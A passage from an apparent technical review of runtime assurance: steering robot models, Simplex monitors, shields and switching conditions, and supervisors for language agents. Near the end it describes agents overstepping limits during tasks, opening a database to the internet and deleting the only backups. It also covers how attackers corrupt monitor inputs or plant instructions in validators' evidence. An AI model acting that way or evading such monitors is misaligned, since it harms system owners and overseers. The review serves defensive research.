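The published settings don't fully explain the results. At 14 cm/s, the gap to the target is 16 cm/s, so the proportional term is 64 and the strength should stay at its maximum of 20, which ruined the tasks when it was fixed. If the software measured speed in metres per second, the same term would be 0.64, which would fit the small effect on LIBERO better. It also isn't clear why the steering should raise the arm in particular, since the researchers searched for neurons associated with up, down, left, right, forward and backward, and the PID controller gives all of the selected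 ones the same strength.

### Feedback from the activations

A world action model predicts how a scene will change and what the robot should do. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) steer such models to keep them working when the camera has a different orientation, the gripper starts in an unusual position or the images contain noise.

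Their method compares activations from normal and disturbed inputs. It compresses the activations at each layer l into a shorter vector z_l and finds the direction v that leads from disturbed to normal. If β* is the desired strength along that direction, the gap is

e_l = β* − v·z_l

A small change in one layer has a roughly linear effect on the next, so the researchers can use a standard method from optimal control, the linear quadratic regulator. It chooses changes u_l to minimise

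Σ_l (δz_lᵀ Q δz_l + u_lᵀ R u_l) + δz_Lᵀ Q_L δz_L, subject to δz_{l+1} = A_l δz_l + B_l u_l

Here δz_l = −e_l v is the difference from the desired activations, L is the last layer, and A_l and B_l describe how differences and interventions carry over to the next layer. Q and Q_L set the cost of missing the target, and R sets the cost of intervening. The solution is

u_l = K_l e_l v

where software calculates the matrices K_l by working backwards from the last layer. In a single-layer case with one number, A = B = Q_L = 1 and no other cost for missing the target, the controller corrects half the gap if R = 1 and a quarter if R = 3.

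The table compares this controller with a fixed steering vector in three models. It gives average success rates on selected LIBERO tasks in simulation, with standard errors of about 4 to 5 points.

| Model | Disturbance | No steering | Fixed vector | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera orientation | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
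| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper position | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | Camera orientation | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Gripper position | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Feedback had the highest average in most cases, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. The largest improvement, 41 points for image noise in Cosmos-Policy, came from the fixed vector. Feedback's advantage was clearest in LingBot-VA, where it avoided most of the harm the fixed vector caused.

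Hong and colleagues could partly predict these results before steering. They reduced the activations to three dimensions and tested how well a linear boundary separated normal from disturbed ones. The separation was clear in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT but poor in LingBot-VA, and the gains from steering were larger where separation was better. This check is easy to run before building a controller. But they chose groups of tasks whose activations were similar in Cosmos-Policy and reused those groups for LingBot-VA, which may have favoured Cosmos-Policy.

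Babu and colleagues' PID controller gets its feedback from the arm's height or speed, while Hong and colleagues' controller uses only activations. It can therefore correct a change before the robot moves, but it can't detect what happens afterwards in the decoder, the motors or the surroundings.

### One command through a speed limiter

Suppose a robot arm has a limiter, a few lines of ordinary code that cap speed commands at 1.0 metre per second. Engineers steer the model towards "fast" and also run a probe for "fast" on its activations.

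| Where engineers measure | No steering | Steering | Stronger steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for "fast" | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Speed from the action decoder | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Speed after the limiter | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Measured speed of the arm | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Steering raises the decoder's command by 0.5 but the arm's speed by only 0.1. Stronger steering raises the probe's score and the command further, but the speed stays the same. The limiter acts only on speed, so stronger steering can still cause side effects, such as closing the gripper too early.

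Feedback from the activations would not fix this. A controller that targets a probe score of 0.95 stops adjusting once the score reaches 0.95, even though the arm is moving at 0.95 metres per second instead of 1.4.

Feedback from the measured speed has a different problem, which control engineers call integral windup. With a target of 1.4, the gap stays at 0.45, and the sum in the PID formula reaches 9 after 20 steps. Suppose the target then drops to 0.8. If the arm continues at 0.95, each step subtracts only 0.15, so the sum keeps pushing the model towards "fast" for 60 steps before it returns to zero. Engineers usually prevent this by pausing the sum while a limiter is active, but this requires the limiter to report when it has changed a command.

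The limiter is working as intended by keeping the arm within a safe speed. The next section covers what such an override can guarantee.

### Measuring the effect at the system's output

Reconstruction error inside a block can be low even when the system fails. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the average of π0.5's activations over 50 action tokens. The reconstruction error was at most 5%, but when they put the reconstructions back into the model, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. With SAEs trained on individual tokens, the success rate was 81.3%.

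Engineers need to record the activations, the decoder's command, the command after any limiter, the movement and whether the task succeeded. If the activations change but the command does not, the decoder or a later layer did not pass the change on. If the command changes but the movement does not, the cause is probably a limiter, the controller or a physical obstacle. Comparing steered runs with unsteered runs, and with runs steered by a random vector of equal length, shows how much of the effect depends on the chosen direction.

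The same approach applies to language-model agents that use tools. Suppose engineers steer a customer-service agent to be more cautious about refunds. Its messages may sound more cautious while it approves the same refunds. Or it may request fewer large refunds with no effect on payments, because a permission rule was already blocking large refunds. The engineers should measure how many refunds the payment software makes and what proportion of customers' problems the agent resolves.

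The prompt-injection study by Dong and colleagues, described earlier, counted both successful attacks and completed tasks in this way, although it added text instead of changing activations. Its constant and probe-triggered reminders resemble fixed and feedback steering in robots, respectively.

Feedback may be harder to use when an agent calls software tools. A robot arm makes hundreds of small movements, so a controller can correct an error in the next one. But an agent may make a payment with a single call, and measuring the result afterwards is too late to prevent a mistake. For such actions, the controller would have to check the proposed call before the software runs it.

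## What can a non-neural supervisor guarantee about a neural component?

The speed limiter in the previous section guarantees that the robot arm never receives a command above 1.0 metre per second, whatever the neural network outputs, but a slow arm can still hit someone. Runtime assurance aims to guarantee how the whole system behaves, again without proving anything about the network. Engineers verify a simpler controller, and a monitor switches to it before the system reaches a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe.

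The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the late 1990s for testing and upgrading controllers on running systems. It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. Nobody has to verify it.
- A safe controller does less (it may only stop the car), but it is simple enough to verify.
- A monitor checks the state of the system and switches to the safe controller when necessary.

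### When to switch

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) distinguishes three sets of states. The safe set S contains every acceptable state. The recoverable set R contains the states from which the safe controller can bring the system back to normal without leaving S. The trigger set T contains the states in which the monitor leaves the neural controller in charge, and it must lie inside R.

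Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres from a parked lorry. It is still in S because it hasn't hit anything. But braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it is outside R and switching now would be too late. Al-Eryani says that confusing S with R is a common error in applied work.

The monitor therefore has to switch early enough to allow for delays and measurement errors. Let x̂ be the estimated state and ε the largest possible error in it. Let δ be the longest time before the safe controller could take effect if the monitor waited for its next check. The neural controller may stay in charge only if

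Reach(x, δ) ⊆ R for every state x within ε of x̂

where Reach(x, δ) contains every state the system could enter within time δ, whatever the neural controller does. If the condition holds, the monitor can safely wait for its next check. If it fails, the monitor switches at once, and the previous check has already ensured that the safe controller will take over inside R.

For a car that keeps a constant speed v during the delay and then brakes with deceleration a, the switching distance is

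d = v²/(2a) + vδ + ε

With the half-second delay from the earlier braking example and a sensing error of up to 2 metres, this is 22.5 + 7.5 + 2 = 32 metres. The table shows how the distance changes with other assumptions.

| Situation at 15 m/s | Braking | Delay | Sensing error | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed during the delay | 22.5 m | 7.5 m | 2 m | 32.0 m |
| Network may accelerate at 3 m/s² during the delay | 27.2 m | 7.9 m | 2 m | 37.1 m |
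| Constant speed, wet road (deceleration of 3 m/s²) | 37.5 m | 7.5 m | 2 m | 47.0 m |

If the monitor still used 32 metres on the wet road, the car could hit the lorry at about 9.5 metres per second. If it always used 47 metres, it would be safe in all three cases but would often take over from the network unnecessarily.

### Blocking single actions

Switching replaces the neural controller, while shielding leaves it in place but checks each action it proposes and blocks or changes the unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the two, shielding against isolated unsafe actions and switching when the assumptions behind the neural controller no longer hold.

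Suppose the car is 36 metres from the lorry, the network outputs an action every half second, and the brakes respond at once. If the network outputs an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the car will be 28.1 metres from the lorry at the next decision and will need 29.2 metres to stop, including the sensing error, so the shield blocks the action. If the network outputs a constant speed instead, the car will have 28.5 metres left and need 24.5, so the shield allows it. Half a second later, holding that speed again would leave 21 metres, less than the 24.5 needed, so the shield would block it.

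A shield must always have a safe action to substitute, here full braking, so it depends on a recoverable set just as switching does. The €200 refund limit described earlier is also a shield, but a simpler one, because it compares an action with a written limit without predicting anything.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built Simplex around neural controllers for two physical systems. They ran each network under Linux and put the safe controller and monitor in a separate virtual machine on the same chip. A hypervisor, which divides a computer between virtual machines, kept the two apart, and only the safe side could command the motors, so a crash or an intrusion on the Linux side would not disable the monitor.

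In the pendulum, a rod swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm, and the controller has to balance it upright. The state x consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The researchers approximated the recoverable set with an ellipsoid:

xᵀPx < 1

The matrix P was chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible without including states the safe controller could not recover from. The value xᵀPx is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor switches to the safe controller when the state leaves the ellipsoid, and returns control to the network when xᵀPx falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching between the controllers.

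In a demonstration, someone pushed the pendulum hard, and it began to lose its balance under the network's control. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which restored the balance, and then the network took over again.

This monitor checked only the current state, not where the network's next command could take the pendulum. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction, but they left it out because computing time was short, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and they never saw a failure. When they varied the model's parameters by 5% and sampled the ellipsoid's edge, they found no state that the safe controller could not recover from. This is good evidence that no such state exists, but not proof.

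Timing was tight as well. The controller had to act every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds. The monitor also checks whether the network's output is fresh, so late output can trigger a switch.

The other system was a wheeled rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor using a camera and lidar. As the rover approached an obstacle, ordinary code capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers set the distance for each step by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor.

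The rover stopped in time when driven at a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second. When a cardboard box was thrown in front of it, the code triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. In another test, a simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands. The rover still reached the end of the corridor, and the code capped its speed several times along the way.

The protection was weaker at the sides, where the researchers made the zones small to avoid constant stops in a corridor only about two metres wide. They argued that this was safe because the network's output could not exceed 1 metre per second. But this argument relied on a component that the design treats as untrustworthy, and the simulated attack removed the limit. The rover did not crash, but the researchers report only single demonstrations and no failure rates for either system.

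### Letting the monitor use neural outputs

A cautious monitor can stop a system so often that it becomes useless. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce this problem in a self-driving car. They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional lidar algorithm looks for obstacles that the neural network has missed. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

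y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. A distant obstacle therefore has to be taller. From this formula, engineers can calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the algorithm cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may make an emergency stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

In Synergistic Simplex, the safety software also uses the lane boundaries that the neural network detects. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther to the side.

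Designers normally forbid safety software from using neural outputs, because a neural fault could then disable the software meant to catch neural faults. Bansal and colleagues allow it under a condition they define using a graph, with an arrow from each component to every component that depends on it. The safety software may use a neural output only if no path of arrows connects that output with the obstacle detector in either direction.

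Lane detection meets this condition. A network that prepares images for the obstacle detector does not, because one fault there could hide an obstacle from both the detector and the safety software. The researchers also exclude outputs computed from the detector's results, since feeding these back would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

They prove that if the obstacle detector fails while lane detection works, the car is as safe as with Perception Simplex. If both fail, it is less safe. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault makes the car's plan unsafe, f₂ the probability that an uncorrected obstacle fault does so, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety software. The probability of an unsafe plan is then

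- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂ with the network alone.

With invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, these are 10%, 50.5% and 91%. The added risk is marginal, as Bansal and colleagues call it, only if f₃ is small or the two faults rarely occur together. Their condition does not ensure that joint faults are rare. In their experiment, one network, TransFuser++, produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or heavy rain might corrupt both at once.

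Tests of the design used the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs per case. To imitate a missed obstacle, the tests replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road.

| System | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
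| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The lane information made the car much more useful in this situation. The obstacles were stationary, the weather was clear, and there was no other traffic. The researchers also assumed that lane detection was correct, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the safety software receives a wrong lane boundary.

Before the safety software overrides the network, it can also send the network the limits that its plan violated and request a new plan. It checks the new plan and brakes if that is unsafe too. TransFuser++ can't accept such limits, so the researchers tested this feedback with a different planner in the nuPlan simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 routes that had an obstacle in its lane. They give no result for the same planner without the feedback, so it is unclear how much the feedback contributed.

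### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack

Zheng and colleagues place Simplex in a larger framework, the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, for robots and vehicles that use foundation models such as large language and vision-language models. The stack has three groups of methods for use before deployment and a Simplex layer for use during operation. The paper is a research agenda that cites work on individual parts of the stack but reports no experiment with the complete stack.

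| Part | What the stack proposes | Example of existing work |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Neural models describe the scene as explicit objects and relations, which other software can check | NeuroSymLand, which uses such descriptions to choose drone landing sites |
| Testing | Tests find the conditions in which the system fails and set the monitor's thresholds | TARGET, which turns traffic regulations into simulated driving tests |
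| Verification | Engineers prove properties of small components and interfaces, then turn them into monitors | Safety proofs for neural controllers combined with a model of the vehicle, including an emergency braking system |
| Operation | A monitor blocks unsafe actions or switches to a verified controller | RusTReach, which calculates reachable states while a learned policy navigates |

The stack keeps proofs and test results separate. Suppose engineers prove that a car will stop in time if its distance error is below 2 metres, and the error stays below that limit in 9,990 of 10,000 test measurements. The proof applies only when the error is below 2 metres, and the tests indicate how often that happens. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold set by testing does not become a formal guarantee when a verified monitor uses it. They also note that software can't monitor every property,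 because some depend on hidden physical states. Road friction, which changed the braking distance so much in the earlier example, is often hidden in this way.

No one yet knows whether evidence from all these parts can support a single safety claim for a realistic system. Zheng and colleagues list this among the main open problems.

### Hazards, fallbacks and time

A monitor protects only against the hazards covered by its definition of the safe set. The guarantees of Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex cover obstacles that the network fails to detect, if those obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. They do not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road, or a wrong turn.

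The safe controller must also be safe in the situation where it takes over. Stopping is usually a good response to an obstacle, but not on a level crossing. The controller must also be strong enough to keep the system safe. Al-Eryani simulated a mobile network in which a learned policy distributes traffic between cells, the areas that separate antennas serve. An attacker's phones added genuine traffic to one cell. The monitor received correct measurements and switched to the safe controller when it should have. That controller kept the network in its safe set when the attacker added two sessions per period, but not when the attacker added five.

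Every part of the system has to work within time limits. The rover's lidar scanned ten times a second, so at 3 metres per second the rover travelled 30 centimetres between scans. Calculating all reachable states gives a more precise switching condition than a fixed distance, but it takes longer, and a controller that has to act every 4 milliseconds can't use a late answer.

### Switching on corrupted measurements

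The switching condition allows for a sensing error of at most ε, but an attacker who controls some of the sensors can make the error as large as they like. Al-Eryani asks when a monitor can still evaluate the condition. The main example is the mobile network, where many measurements come from phones, which an attacker can own.

In a simpler case, several sensors measure the distance to the lorry, and an attacker controls at most q of them. If q is 1 and the readings are 50, 50 and 20 metres, the true distance must be 50, because any other value would make at least two sensors wrong. If q is 2 and the readings are 50, 50, 20 and 20, either value could be true. In general, the monitor needs at least 2q + 1 sensors, so that at least one is left after removing any 2q.

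In most systems the sensors measure different things, and software works out the state from several readings over time. The system is "2q-sparse observable" if the remaining readings still determine the state after any 2q sensors are removed. Al-Eryani proves that a monitor that switches only after the state has left T can guarantee safety against q corrupted sensors if and only if the system has this property. The proof assumes a linear model, no measurement noise, no reaction delay, and a learned controller that can drive the system into the unsafe states that the attacker hides.

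Without the property, the attacker can make a safe and an unsafe course of events produce identical readings, which neither more computing power nor a better-trained anomaly detector can tell apart.

The monitor can still keep the system safe by switching whenever any state that fits the readings is outside T. With readings of 50, 50, 20 and 20 metres and a switching distance of 32, it would stop the car. But this lets the attacker stop the car whenever they want. In one simulation, each cell's load had to stay within 1 of its target. A monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation never switched, and the true deviation reached 52.9. The cautious monitor switched at step 13, and the deviation peaked at 0.58.

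Honest measurement noise also makes the cautious monitor switch more often. If v̄ is the largest total noise over the period the monitor examines, two states that fit the same readings can differ by up to

D = 2v̄/γ

where γ measures how clearly the remaining sensors reveal the state after the removal of any 2q. Suppose the learned controller should be free to operate up to a deviation of 0.20 and the monitor switches at 0.30. It avoids needless switches only if D is at most 0.10. In Al-Eryani's example, γ is 0.913, so noise of 0.03 gives a D of 0.07, which is acceptable, while noise of 0.1 gives 0.22.

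A few sensors that an attacker cannot reach can greatly increase the number of corrupted measurements a monitor tolerates. In a simulated ring of six cells with six phone-based measurements, two trusted counters inside the base stations let the monitor tolerate one corrupted measurement. With three trusted counters, it tolerated corruption of all six, because the counters alone determined the state.

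Defining the hazard more narrowly can also help. With two counters, the monitor tolerated one corrupted measurement, but it tolerated three when safety depended only on the total load.

These numbers come from a small linear model and may not hold elsewhere. The attack also requires exact knowledge of the system. When the attacker's model was wrong by 1%, the attack became detectable in 92% of trials. Al-Eryani leaves reaction delay to a companion paper that is still in preparation.

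### What remains for language agents

Engineers can guarantee that a language agent with access to a company's servers obeys narrow permission rules like those described earlier, as long as it can act only through tool calls that ordinary code checks. They can do this even though they have no equation for the agent like the one for braking distance.

Harm is often harder to specify. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to repair a database connection and opens the database to the whole internet. The command is valid, and the agent has permission to change the firewall. Another agent has to free disk space and deletes a folder called "active", which contains the only usable backups. A rule could forbid either action, but someone would have to anticipate that action.

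As with payments, the check has to come before the action. But doing nothing is not always a safe fallback, because a nearly full disk may soon fill up.

He and Yu have a panel of language models vote on each proposed change:

1. The agent submits the change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a signed record of the evidence it used.
2. Software chooses validators from different model families and gives them different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator.
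3. Each validator works in an isolated environment with a read-only copy of the relevant system data. It votes for or against the change and signs its vote.
4. Software combines the votes, giving more weight to validators with a better record. Riskier changes need stronger approval, and some roles have a veto.
5. A trusted program runs the change only if the signatures and the result of the vote are valid.

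The program in the last step can guarantee that no change runs without the required approval, as long as its host and keys remain secure. It can't guarantee that an approved change is safe, and He and Yu do not claim that it can. They report that, in 500 invented scenarios, a single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. The vote added a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk. The safety figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, in which harm is hardest to specify.

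The benefit of a panel depends on whether its members make different mistakes. If three validators each approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and all three had to agree, the panel would let through 0.6% of unsafe changes with independent errors and 18.5% with identical errors. He and Yu therefore estimate from past decisions how often validators fail together, and assume that models from the same family make highly correlated errors unless they have better evidence. Their threat model also includes an attacker who plants instructions in the evidence that all the validators read.

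Al-Eryani's argument applies to monitors that read only what agents write. If an attacker can influence all those messages, the monitor has no trustworthy measurement. In a simulation, five agents honestly reported what their corrupted measurements implied. A trust score based on how well their reports agreed never fell below 0.48, even as the network left its safe set. The same score dropped to 0.02 for an agent that reported something wrong. The validators in He and Yu's design are better placed because trusted software gives them system data directly, but they remain vulnerable if an attacker has falsified that data.

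Language models have no authority in *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), an engineering system from the company MSBAI for work such as aircraft simulation and collision avoidance in orbit. The language models translate people's requests into a structured format and help them review evidence. Specialised neural models propose actions, a rules engine checks each one against hard limits, and a physics program that engineers have already validated makes the final decision. The paper describes this as Simplex applied across a hierarchy of agents.

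The company that developed GURU reports that, in its own tests, the system raised the share of aerodynamic simulations that reached a stable solution from under 1% to 74%, in 100 attempts on unfamiliar aircraft shapes. This measures usefulness, not how often the supervisor would prevent an accident. The company also says that several of the mechanisms needed for reactor control are still research targets.

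GURU's approach requires a trusted way to calculate the right answer. Physics provides one for the path of a satellite, but no solver can calculate whether a customer deserves a refund or whether an email is misleading.

For some of these actions, engineers can create a recoverable set by delaying the final effect. Software can keep deleted files for 30 days or hold a payment for one day. The switching condition then depends on whether people can notice the mistake and reverse it before the delay ends. In Paul and Nandy's incident study, people took 4.2 days on average to detect a silent failure, so a one-day hold on payments would often be too short. No later action can fully undo a sent email or a leaked password, so the agent would need approval before it acts.
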